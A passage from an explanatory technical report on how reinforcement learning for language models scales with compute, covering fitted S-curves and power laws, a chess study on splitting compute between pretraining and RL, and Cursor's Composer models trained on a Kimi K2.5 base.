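| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Larger batches and longer answers slow the model's improvement at first. At 16,000 GPU-hours, the run with 768 attempts per step had made 97% of its total gain, while the run with 2,048 had made only 66%. A developer comparing the runs at that point would have picked the smaller batch. The fitted curves cross between 30,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours, depending on the starting score, and the larger batch stays ahead after that.

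Training longer cannot raise a low ceiling, because more compute only moves the score closer to that ceiling, A. A developer can still put the model on a different curve by changing the recipe mid-run, as DeepSeek did when it doubled R1-Zero's maximum answer length.

Ceiling and speed are less cleanly separated than the slides suggest. When the team reversed one choice at a time in the complete recipe, the ceilings stayed within about 0.02 of one another, even with the old loss or the old precision. Going back to the DAPO loss lowered B, the speed parameter, from 2.01 to 1.77 but barely affected A, the ceiling. The rise in the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 with higher precision therefore depended on what else was in the recipe. Khatri and colleagues still recommend the higher precision, partly because it helped with Scout.

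The largest differences in ceiling also come from the shortest runs. The early baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its answers hit the length limit, and most of the improved versions lasted only to 5,000 or 7,000. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of overlapping generation and training. The abstract lists it among the choices that mainly affect speed, but according to an appendix it raises the ceiling.

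The team measures compute in GPU-hours, so faster software also lowers Cmid. If every step ran twice as fast, Cmid would halve. Part of the benefit of overlapping generation with training comes from faster steps.

### Straight lines

Other developers report gains that show no sign of flattening. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that pass@1 and pass@16 both grew log-linearly during the model's reinforcement learning, so each tenfold increase in compute added the same number of points. Meta concludes that training made the model more reliable without making its reasoning less varied.

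Those straight lines show results on problems the model trained on. Meta also reports that accuracy rose smoothly on tasks the model had not seen, but results on trained and unseen problems can diverge, as they did in Yue and colleagues' long run. Sixteen attempts are also few for a test of variety, since the base models in that study often overtook the RL-trained models only with many more attempts.

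Meta measures compute in steps, but using GPU-hours would not necessarily change the shape of the curve. If GPU-hours grow as a power of the number of steps, a line that is straight on a logarithmic compute axis stays straight when the unit changes, though its slope differs.

A straight line and the S-curve are hard to tell apart in the middle, so a straight-line trend there is consistent with the curve. In the worked example, a line through the scores at 1,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours stays within about 2 points of the curve between them. At a million GPU-hours, the line predicts 0.73 and the curve 0.60. At about 47 million, the line passes 1, which is impossible for a share of correct answers.

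This matters for Ord's argument because he read a similar slope from a chart of o1's training that covers only a hundredfold range of compute. If OpenAI's curve also flattens, matching the gain from a GPT generation through reinforcement learning alone would take even more than the millionfold increase in compute he estimated, or would be impossible with the same recipe. Better recipes would reduce the compute needed.

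### A power law for errors

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* also describes its results as log-linear, but there the straight line relates the logarithm of the error rate to the logarithm of compute. The team trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, on 50,000 mathematics problems. Their law is

log(error rate) = −k × log(compute) + E

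where k measures how efficiently a model learns and E depends on where it starts. With k = 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error rate by about 21%. A model that starts with 80% errors would go to 64%, then 50%, then 40%, so its score would rise by 16, 13 and 10 points. The gains shrink, but the law has no ceiling below a perfect score.

Khatri and colleagues' own power law was wrong in the same way, predicting a ceiling of 1.0 for a run that levelled off near 0.65. The Qwen2.5 runs may have been too short to level off, since they extend to around 10^20 FLOP, compared with a rough estimate of 1.6 × 10^22 for R1-Zero.

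When fitted to models of up to 32 billion weights, the law closely predicted how efficiently the 72-billion-weight model would learn. Larger models learned more from the same compute, but the advantage shrank beyond 32 billion weights. At first, the 32-billion-weight model did better than the 72-billion-weight model at equal compute, because each of its steps used less compute and so it could take more of them.

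The study also tested how often a developer can reuse the same problems. With total training held fixed, a 7-billion-weight model did about as well when trained on each problem up to 25 times as when every problem was new. At 100 repetitions it clearly overfitted. ScaleRL's average of about 18 passes is below 25, but the reuse test ran for only about 100 steps, so it does not rule out overfitting in a run of 7,400 steps.

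### How to divide the attempts

A compute budget leaves open how many attempts to make at each problem. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this with about 120,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H200 processors and three models of 4 to 8 billion weights. (This is a different group from Cheng, Huang and colleagues, who ran the BoxNet test.) They count compute in attempts:

compute = problems per batch × attempts per problem × number of updates

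With 32 problems per batch, for example, a budget of 1,024,000 attempts could allow either 4,000 updates with 8 attempts per problem or 250 updates with 128 attempts per problem.

Few attempts per problem and many updates worked best when the budget was small. As the budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off. On easy problems, which the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, it levelled off at 512, and 2,048 attempts brought no further improvement. On hard problems, which the model solved at most once in 16 tries, it levelled off earlier.

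On easy problems, more attempts mainly made the model more consistent, so it more often got all of four answers right, while on hard ones they helped it find rare successes, so it more often got at least one of four right. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, going from 16 to 128 attempts raises the chance of at least one success from 15% to 72%. But a large group also uses many attempts on problems the model cannot yet solve at all, which is probably why very large groups were not worthwhile on the hard set.

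An update that helps the model with one problem can also make it worse at another. By the end of training, the model gave almost no correct answers to some of the easy problems it could solve at the start. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that larger groups spread progress more evenly across problems.

Khatri and colleagues saw almost no effect from changing the number of attempts per problem between 8 and 32. But they tested a much narrower range than *IsoCompute Playbook*, and they held the total batch fixed, so more attempts per problem meant fewer problems. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, runs with few attempts per problem improved faster at first but levelled off lower than runs with more. The same model and problems can therefore produce several different S-curves, and a fit to one of them shows only what that way of dividing the budget can achieve.

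### How far the forecasts hold

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested an S-curve and a straight line on their two Qwen3 runs, one trained on mathematics alone and one on mathematics and code. They fitted both to the first 200 steps, then trained to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

Over the first 200 steps, the straight line and the S-curve were often almost impossible to tell apart. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with added code flattened and followed the S-curve better on most of the tests. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had no reason to notice this because they had tested only problems like the ones in training.

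The fitted ceilings were much less dependable than the short-term forecasts. The team fitted each S-curve twice, once with compute measured in GPU-hours and once in training steps. A real limit on what the model can learn should not depend on the unit used.

| Training data and test | Score at step 200 | Ceiling, from GPU-hours | Ceiling, from steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code, MATH500 | 88.3% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
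| Mathematics, AIME 2024 | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.9% |
| Mathematics, ACPBench (planning) | 66.1% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Mathematics and code, LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% |
| Mathematics, LiveCodeBench | 35.3% | 100% | 100% |

For the run with added code, one fit implies that the model had almost finished improving at programming, while the other implies that it could still gain nearly 12 points. In the last row, both fits reached a ceiling of 100%, the highest value the team allowed, which means only that the data showed no flattening. The fit based on GPU-hours put the midpoint at more than a million GPU-hours.

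A run has to go well past its midpoint before we can estimate its ceiling. The fitted part of ScaleRL's long run extended to more than four times the compute at its midpoint, which helps explain why its estimate was so stable. In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues used straight lines because most of their runs stopped before the curve flattened. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a study of theorem proving that uses the same kind of S-curve, treats the fitted ceiling only as a supplement to long runs, since nobody can observe the true ceiling.

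Even a well-estimated ceiling applies only to the tasks tested. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with small batches, scores on the held-out problems kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stalled. In the Qwen2.5 study, training on mathematics brought little improvement in code or science and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. The choice of training problems may matter just as much, and ScaleRL used mostly one set. Lambert observes in *How to scale RL* (Interconnects, 2025) that models with 8 billion weights can learn to solve most problems of this kind from a simple set of worked solutions. Harder problems might give a different curve.

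Lambert also sees a different use for these curves than for pretraining scaling laws, which developers use to choose a model's size and data before training it. ScaleRL's curves help developers decide which reinforcement learning method to keep running on a model they already have, but not which model to start from. The starting model can matter more than the method. Scout passed the 8-billion-weight model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute that model used, and Shen and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes the curve steeper even when the model's size stays the same.

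## The chess study: dividing compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning

Researchers can work out how much compute to use for pretraining before reinforcement learning begins by running reinforcement learning on many base models that differ only in size and amount of training data. In July 2026, Shen and colleagues published such an experiment with small language models that play chess. They found that a better-pretrained model scores higher after reinforcement learning and improves faster during it. As total compute grew, the best split gave reinforcement learning a larger share.

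### Why chess

The experiment would be extremely expensive with ordinary language models, but chess models can be tiny and still play sensibly. The largest pretraining runs in the study used 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/17,000 of the compute used for the Olmo 3 base model.

Chess also makes it easier to know whether a model has already seen a given problem, which is hard with the vast amount of text used to pretrain a language model. Shen and colleagues had a record of every game in their data, and they removed any game that passed through a position they later used for post-training or testing. Because a chess position has only a few dozen legal moves, they could also estimate the model's probability for every move before and after reinforcement learning, which nobody can do for all possible solutions to a mathematics problem.

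The models are much closer to language models than to AlphaZero. They process a game as a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 81, learn first by predicting human moves, and use no tree search.

### From human games to puzzles

The team pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. They fitted their main results to reinforcement learning runs on 36 combinations of model size and pretraining data, using four of the sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million weights). To test the results, they also ran reinforcement learning on four held-out models with 32 or 410 million weights.

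The team used supervised fine-tuning on synthetic reasoning between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For each of 33,000 puzzles, a pretrained model generated eight first moves and several possible continuations of each. The training text listed these lines one after another and ended with the one a chess engine rated best. The models thus learned to list candidate lines before choosing a move.

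Reinforcement learning used GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles, most of them fairly easy. Each step used 256 puzzles, with eight attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

pavelslab-nyu's *Chess-SFT-Models*, the team's public collection of fine-tuned models, lists their puzzle scores before reinforcement learning. These are some of them:

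| Weights | Pretraining tokens | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 5.3 billion | 7.0% | 37.3% |
| 20 million | 53 billion | 10.6% | 49.8% |
| 200 million | 5.3 billion | 30.3% | 73.9% |
| 200 million | 53 billion | 36.5% | 81.0% |
| 680 million | 48 billion | 43.4% | 81.4% |

Giving the 20-million-weight model ten times as much data raised its pass@1 by 3.6 points, while making the model ten times larger raised it by more than 20 points.

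### The joint law

For each of the 36 runs, Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the score against the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute. They then looked for properties of the pretrained model that predict the height and slope of that line. Their law is

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

C is the reinforcement learning compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts human games it has not seen.

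The first part, f(L), is the score at 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning, where the second part is zero. This score rises as pretraining loss falls. Lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 raises the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token only from about 61% to about 64%, but according to the published fit, it raises the score on medium-difficulty puzzles from 24% to 43%.

The second part contains the slope, g(N, T), the number of points the model gains each time reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold. When the team refitted the law, leaving out one model size at a time, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised the slope by 1.6 to 1.9 points, and ten times as many weights raised it by 0.4 to 1.4. If a model gains 5 points per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, a model of the same size with ten times as much pretraining data would gain almost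 7.

The rank correlation between loss and the final score is 0.99 in absolute value. However, the runs for 20-million-weight models end well before 10^20 FLOP, so their scores at that point are extrapolations.

The result for the slope is weaker. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the slope's correlation with the logarithm of the token count is 0.84. On the easiest puzzles, the larger and longer-pretrained models were soon close to their maximum, so their slopes were small. The slope also depends partly on which part of the S-curve a run covers.

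The runs also differ in length. In Pre2Post-Chess-RL's *Chess-RL-Models*, the collection of models saved during reinforcement learning, most of the 20-million-weight runs lasted 3,000 to 5,000 steps, while the four released runs with 680 million weights stopped after 500 to 2,000. Only the smallest models trained long enough for the team to estimate a ceiling. These ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss.

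To test the law, the team left out each run in turn and predicted it from the others. The typical error was 1.9 points. It was 2.3 points for the four models with 32 or 410 million weights, which were not used in the fit. When the team left out all the runs of one size, the error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the 680-million-weight models. The law is therefore much less accurate for models larger than those it was fitted to.

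*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) provides some independent evidence that pretraining matters. In that study, general-purpose language models trained on chess with reinforcement learning stopped improving far below expert level, even when a chess network graded each move. The study found evidence that this happened because the models understood chess poorly after pretraining.

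### The best split

For the 20-million-weight model, the team could measure the best split directly. They had ten versions with different amounts of pretraining, and scores from many points in each reinforcement learning run, so they could compare short pretraining followed by a lot of reinforcement learning with long pretraining followed by a little, at the same total compute. As total compute grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%.

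Part of this increase probably comes from keeping the model small. Increasing the pretraining data from 21 billion to 53 billion tokens raised its pass@1 before reinforcement learning by less than a point. A developer with more compute would normally train a larger model, but here the only alternative to more pretraining data was more reinforcement learning.

Shen and colleagues also let the model size vary. They combined the joint law with a formula that predicts pretraining loss from the number of weights and tokens, then calculated scores for hypothetical models with 20 million to 2 billion weights, at 260 compute budgets and about 400 splits of each. The best share for reinforcement learning is about 20% at the budget where 50 million weights first becomes the best size, and about 28% at the budget where 680 million does.

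These shares are fractions of total compute, but most reinforcement learning figures for commercial models are relative to pretraining compute. The last column converts the shares to that form, ignoring the small amount of compute used for supervised fine-tuning.

| Evidence | Share of total compute | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Measured, 20 million weights, smallest budget | 5% | 5% |
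| Measured, 20 million weights, largest budget | 32% | 47% |
| Fitted law, 50 million weights | about 20% | 25% |
| Fitted law, 680 million weights | about 28% | 39% |

Under the fitted law, many splits give almost the same score, so the exact percentages matter less than the upward trend. The best amount of pretraining data for each size stays close to the best amount for pretraining alone.

The shares are in FLOP, and reinforcement learning's share of GPU-hours would probably be larger.

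A mistake in fine-tuning may also have made reinforcement learning look more valuable than it was. Fine-tuning used longer sequences than pretraining, and the team meant to adjust how the models represent positions in a sequence but did not apply the adjustment. Applying it improves the scores after fine-tuning, especially for small models, so some of the gain from reinforcement learning may have come from repairing the effects of this mistake.

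### What changed in the choice of moves

Shen and colleagues examined what reinforcement learning does to a model with 50 million weights and 4.6 billion tokens of pretraining. For each puzzle, they sampled 128 pieces of reasoning, calculated the probability of every legal move after each one, and averaged each move's probability across the samples.

The researchers first tested whether reinforcement learning merely sharpens the model's existing move probabilities. If it did, raising all the old probabilities to the same power and rescaling them would give the new ones. With a power of 2, for example, moves at 60%, 30% and 10% would go to 78%, 20% and 2%. The best-fitting single power after 750 steps was 1.35, but it accounted for only 17% of the change in the probabilities. On average, the probabilities became more concentrated on fewer moves, but the change varied a great deal from puzzle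 to puzzle.

On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually among the model's top three before reinforcement learning, which then made it more likely. On hard puzzles, it was more common for a correct move with a probability below 5% to rise into the top three. It was also more common for the correct move to stay outside the top three while the wrong move the model had initially preferred became more likely.

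On one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves. Reinforcement learning then made the correct move the most likely, but a different wrong move kept a substantial probability.

The rare correct moves may not have been new to the model, since a move with a 4% probability has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts.

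The written reasoning improved too. The models considered more and better alternatives, but they did not look further ahead, and they still had difficulty with solutions longer than five moves. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, another chess study, also found that move quality improved substantially during reinforcement learning. Models first fine-tuned to directly name the best move played best, but after reinforcement learning their reasoning was inconsistent with the moves they chose. Models first fine-tuned on sequences of several moves were similarly strong, and their reasoning was consistent with their moves.

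### Why pass@16 hardly rose

Reinforcement learning clearly raised pass@1 in the chess study but had little effect on pass@16. The changes in move choice explain why. Here is an invented example with four puzzles:

| Puzzle | Success rate per attempt | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct move strengthened | 30% → 80% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Hard, rare correct move surfaces | 1% → 20% | 15% → 97% |
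| Hard, wrong move reinforced | 3% → 0.3% | 39% → 5% |
| Hard, wrong move reinforced | 3% → 0.3% | 39% → 5% |
| Average | 9% → 25% | 48% → 52% |

The improvement on the easy puzzle adds a lot to pass@1 but almost nothing to pass@16, because the model would nearly always have solved it within 16 attempts. Losses on two of the hard puzzles mostly offset the large gain on the third. More pretraining, by contrast, kept raising pass@16, so a developer who can check many answers has more reason to put compute into pretraining.

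The fine-tuning stage, which all the chess models went through before reinforcement learning, may also have contributed. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a 1-billion-weight language model with and without supervised fine-tuning first. Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. In the other case, fine-tuning greatly raised pass@32, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned model had already seen solutions to the same questions, which left less to discover during reinforcement learning.

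The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on task difficulty. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million weights on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning on these problems raised pass@1 but not pass@128. When they used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and on longer ones.

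### The same pattern in mathematics

Shen and colleagues also tested their law on text. They pretrained a language model with about 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages, and saved 14 versions of it between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then gave each version the same fine-tuning and up to 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

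As in chess, versions with lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the slope grew almost in proportion to the logarithm of the token count. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to chess. But the team used only one model size and did not work out the best split of compute, so the test supports the two parts of the law but not the 28% figure.

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) provides a little evidence from a more practical setting. A model with an extra 100 billion tokens of mid-training started 2 points ahead of the same model without them on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. After 20 steps of reinforcement learning, it was 2.6 points ahead. The run was too short to show whether the extra data also made reinforcement learning more effective.

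### When more pretraining stops helping

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained more than 100 language models with up to 4 billion weights through every stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning. They found that the benefit of general pretraining levelled off at about 80 to 160 tokens per weight. The 1-billion-weight models improved quickly up to 80 billion tokens, both with and without reinforcement learning, and only slightly after that. On some tasks outside mathematics, results got worse beyond 160 billion tokens.

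Shen and colleagues point out that this is consistent with the chess law. Pretraining loss falls more and more slowly as a model sees more data, so if the final score depends on the loss, the score must level off too.

The type of data also made a large difference in *EvoLM*. One model scored 6% on school-level mathematics problems after fine-tuning, but 21% when fine-tuning followed continued pretraining on 50 billion tokens, 42 billion of them mathematical. Without continued pretraining, reinforcement learning sometimes made results worse, and the benefit of reinforcement learning grew as the team added more mathematical text. A law based only on the number of tokens would not account for these effects of data type.

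Qi and colleagues warn against using versions saved partway through a long pretraining run as substitutes for models trained on less data. Developers usually improve a model towards the end of pretraining by lowering the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights, and versions saved earlier miss this improvement. On the easiest problems in one mathematics test, a model trained on 20 billion tokens from start to finish had a pass@16 of 17.9%, compared with 11.4% for a version saved after 20 billion tokens of a longer run. The chess study avoids this problem because each model had its own complete pretraining run. In the mathematics test, Shen and colleagues gave each saved version a short final phase with a falling learning rate.

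### Starting reinforcement learning during pretraining

Bansal and colleagues asked how early reinforcement learning can begin. They saved versions of their 1-billion-weight model throughout a 50-billion-token pretraining run and trained each one on school-level mathematics problems. For the version saved after 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning worked about as well without supervised fine-tuning as with it.

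Starting this early was unreliable. When reinforcement learning began between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve at all, depending on the random seed. The 18% comes from runs that did improve. Reinforcement learning was also less effective on harder, competition-style problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining substantially increased the gains on these problems. Making the model four times larger raised its scores but did not increase the gain from reinforcement learning.

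Shen and colleagues found only limited gains when they started reinforcement learning from weakly pretrained chess models. Bansal and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can work early in pretraining, but they trained every model until it stopped improving and did not check whether more pretraining would have been a better use of the compute. The two results are therefore compatible. Bansal and colleagues also took their models from the middle of a pretraining run with a falling learning rate, so complete short runs might have done better. A fifth of their pretraining data was mathematical, so 4 billion tokens of ordinary web text might not be enough for reinforcement learning to work.

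Other researchers have tried to make reinforcement learning part of pretraining. In *RLP* (2025), the model writes a short piece of reasoning before it predicts the next token of ordinary text, and the reward depends on whether the reasoning helped the prediction. The method doesn't need problems with known answers, because the text supplies the answer. It would be hard to say how much of such a system's compute went to pretraining and how much to reinforcement learning.

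### What the shares mean for large models

The general pattern in the chess study probably carries over to larger models, because scaling trends in reinforcement learning often have the same shape across models. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a law developed on Qwen2.5 models also fitted Llama models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, even though the Llama models scored lower. But the best settings often differ. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that the best number of attempts per problem depended on the model, the size of the dataset and the difficulty of the problems, although the trend was the same throughout.

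The percentages themselves are much harder to apply to a model as large as Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active weights. A straight line through the fitted shares for 50 million and 680 million weights would reach about 40% at that size. But Kimi K2's pretraining took about 46,000 times as much compute as the largest chess run, and the law was already less accurate at 680 million weights.

The best share of compute for reinforcement learning might not keep rising as budgets grow. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, studied a mathematical model simple enough to analyze directly, in which a single-layer network earns a reward only if it makes a whole series of decisions correctly. The best share for reinforcement learning first rose with the total budget and then fell, because longer supervised fine-tuning became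 worthwhile. It was also larger when the fine-tuning examples contained more errors. The model is far simpler than a language model, so it can't be used to predict the budget at which a language model's best share might start to fall.

As data increases, the part of the loss caused by limited data also shrinks faster in chess than in language. According to the fitted formulas, ten times as much data removes about 79% of it in chess, but only about 48% in language. The benefit of pretraining on more chess games therefore runs out sooner, which would shift compute towards reinforcement learning at smaller budgets than in language.

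Still, the study gives some reason to think that early reasoning models had too little reinforcement learning. By the rough estimate above, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about 0.5% as many FLOP as pretraining, compared with 25% to 39% in the fitted chess law. DeepSeek later concluded that its post-training budget had been too small. But the chess result doesn't show whether 10%, 40% or 100% would have been best.

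The chess study also assumes that a developer starts with nothing and runs both stages. In practice, many developers already have a base model or can download one. If pretraining took 100 units of compute and the developer now has 50 more, they have to compare what those 50 units would add if used for reinforcement learning, for continued pretraining of the same base, or toward pretraining a new one, rather than find the best way to divide 150 units from the beginning.

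## Cursor's Composer models: when added training outweighs the base

In early 2026, Cursor had not yet pretrained a large model of its own, so it started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and trained it further with its own compute. According to Cursor, the added training for Composer 2 took about three times as much compute as training the base model, and the added training for Composer 2.5 took nearly six times as much. A year earlier, the added training for DeepSeek's R1 had taken about 5% as many GPU-hours as training its base. Cursor has published each stage's share of the compute but not the total, which has to be estimated from what is known about Kimi.

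### Four releases in seven months

Composer 1 came out in October 2025. Cursor's *Composer* describes it as a mixture-of-experts model that the company trained for software engineering with reinforcement learning, running hundreds of thousands of isolated coding environments at once. The announcement did not name the base model. Willison's *Composer* quotes a reply from Cursor researcher Sasha Rush: "Our primary focus is on RL post-training." KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* soon reported that Composer 1 relied on a Chinese base model.

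Cursor released Composer 1.5 on February 9, 2026. According to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of the company's announcement, Cursor scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further on the same pretrained model as Composer 1. Digital Applied, a marketing firm, says that post-training used more compute than the base's pretraining. If nearly all of that post-training was reinforcement learning, and the factor of 20 refers to compute, then Composer 1's reinforcement learning used at least 5% as much compute as the base's pretraining.

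The next two models started from Kimi K2.5. The scores are percentages. Those for the first three models come from the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, and those for Composer 2.5 come from The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*.

| Model | Release | Cursor's training | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | October 2025 | Reinforcement learning | 38.0 | 56.9 |
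| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | About 20 times as much | 44.2 | 65.9 |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 73.7 |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | More of both, on harder tasks | 63.2 | 79.8 |

SWE-bench Multilingual is a public test of fixing bugs in several programming languages. CursorBench is a test that Cursor builds from its engineers' coding sessions. Composer 2.5 was scored on a newer version of CursorBench, so its 63.2 is not directly comparable with the 61.3 above it.

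Comparing Composer 1 with 1.5 gives the cleanest measurement of the effect of added reinforcement learning, because both use the same base. With twenty times more of it, Composer 1.5 scored 6.2 points higher on CursorBench and 9.0 higher on SWE-bench Multilingual, or about 5 and 7 points per tenfold increase. These gains may not come from the extra training alone, since Composer 1.5 also learned to write out its reasoning and summarize its own work. Between 1.5 and 2, Cursor changed the base, added continued pretraining and ran new reinforcement learning, so the 17-point rise on CursorBench doesn't show how much each change contributed.

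Cursor started with the last stage of training and was working back towards the first. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead calls this approach "top-down". In May the company announced that it was also training a much larger model from scratch.

### How the base became public

In *Introducing Composer 2*, Cursor credited the improvement to its first continued pretraining run, which it said provided "a far stronger base" for reinforcement learning. It did not mention that someone else had made the original base.

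A developer who goes by Fynn identified the base model within hours. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, he sent the Cursor program's traffic through a server on his own machine and saw that the name of the requested model contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". His post concluding that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" drew 2.6 million views.

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed the Kimi base the same day. In a post that co-founder Aman Sanger shared, Robinson wrote that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base and that "the rest is from our training". He said this was why the test results were so different from Kimi's. Dataconomy reports that Sanger admitted "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base".

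Some people asked whether Cursor had complied with Kimi's license. Robinson said it had, and Moonshot agreed. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 had provided the foundation, and that Cursor used the model under an authorized commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company. Moonshot described Cursor's contribution as "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training", which is more accurate than Fynn's version because it includes both stages.

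### Choosing a base and training it on code

Cursor compared three open models on three tests. The first, FreshBench, consisted of questions about programming knowledge, which Cursor made from cases in which earlier Composer models had needed to look something up. The second measured how accurately a model could reproduce a file after a long series of edits. The third measured how well a model predicted the text of Cursor's private code, which none of the models should have seen in training.

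| Base | FreshBench, correct | Error in tracking edits | Error in predicting Cursor's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

Kimi scored highest on the knowledge test, but DeepSeek did better on the other two. Cursor chose Kimi for its overall strength and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Sanger gave a simpler account on X, writing that Kimi had done best in tests based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. But DeepSeek V3.2 did better in the technical report's only perplexity test, which used Cursor's code.

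Cursor ignored the candidate base models' scores as coding agents because it had found that reinforcement learning changes those scores so much that they are poor predictors of the finished model's performance. The models' knowledge seemed a better predictor, which suggests that Cursor expected to add skill at using tools itself and wanted the base model to supply the rest.

The continued pretraining used a large amount of text, mostly code. Most of the compute went to training on sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase then extended the sequences to 256,000 tokens, followed by brief supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. Throughout the run, the model's error on Cursor's own code fell by a roughly constant amount each time the compute grew by the same factor.

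To check that continued pretraining would help reinforcement learning, the team ran a smaller experiment on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active. They made three versions with different amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each the same fine-tuning and number of reinforcement learning steps. The versions with lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it.

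This agrees with the chess study, in which pretraining loss also predicted the score after reinforcement learning, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from three versions of one model. The reinforcement learning was the same length for all three, so the version with the most continued pretraining also used the most total compute. The experiment therefore shows that continued pretraining helps, but not that it helps more than using the same compute for further reinforcement learning.

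One small part of Composer 2 did start from random weights. Cursor added layers that predict several tokens ahead so the model can answer faster, and the technical report correctly describes these layers as initialized "from scratch".

### Reinforcement learning in the product's own tools

Cursor tried to make the training tasks resemble its customers' work as closely as possible. Each rollout ran in its own virtual machine with a complete programming environment. The model could read and edit files, run commands, and search the code or the web with the same tools it has in the finished product. To support this, Cursor ran a second copy of its product's servers just for training.

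Cursor updated the model with a variant of GRPO. Like the Olmo 3 team, it left out the division by the standard deviation, but it had an additional reason to do so. The reward covered coding style, communication and length as well as correctness, so attempts that were all correct could still get slightly different rewards. Suppose every attempt in a group is correct, but half earn 0.99 and half earn 0.98. Their advantages are +0.005 and −0.005. Dividing by the standard deviation would turn these into +1 and −1, so a trivial difference in style would count as much as correctness does in a group where half the attempts are right and half are wrong.

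The penalty for length was

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort cost 2.0, but going from 99 to 102 units costs only about 0.3. The model therefore has a strong reason to finish easy tasks quickly and little reason to cut corners on long ones. Ord's concern was that reinforcement learning mostly buys better results through longer answers, and here Cursor used part of the training to keep them short.

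Long tasks can also exceed the amount of text a model can process at once. Composer 2 deals with this by summarizing its work and continuing from the summary. The final reward applies to every token the model generates along the way, including the summaries, so training favors summaries that keep what the model needs later. According to VentureBeat, this method led to half as many errors from compressing the text as carefully written summarizing instructions did, and used a fifth as many tokens.

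Cursor never trained on the same task twice. It reports that both the average score and the best-of-K score (the best of K attempts at each task) rose throughout the run. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems, not just using familiar ones more often.

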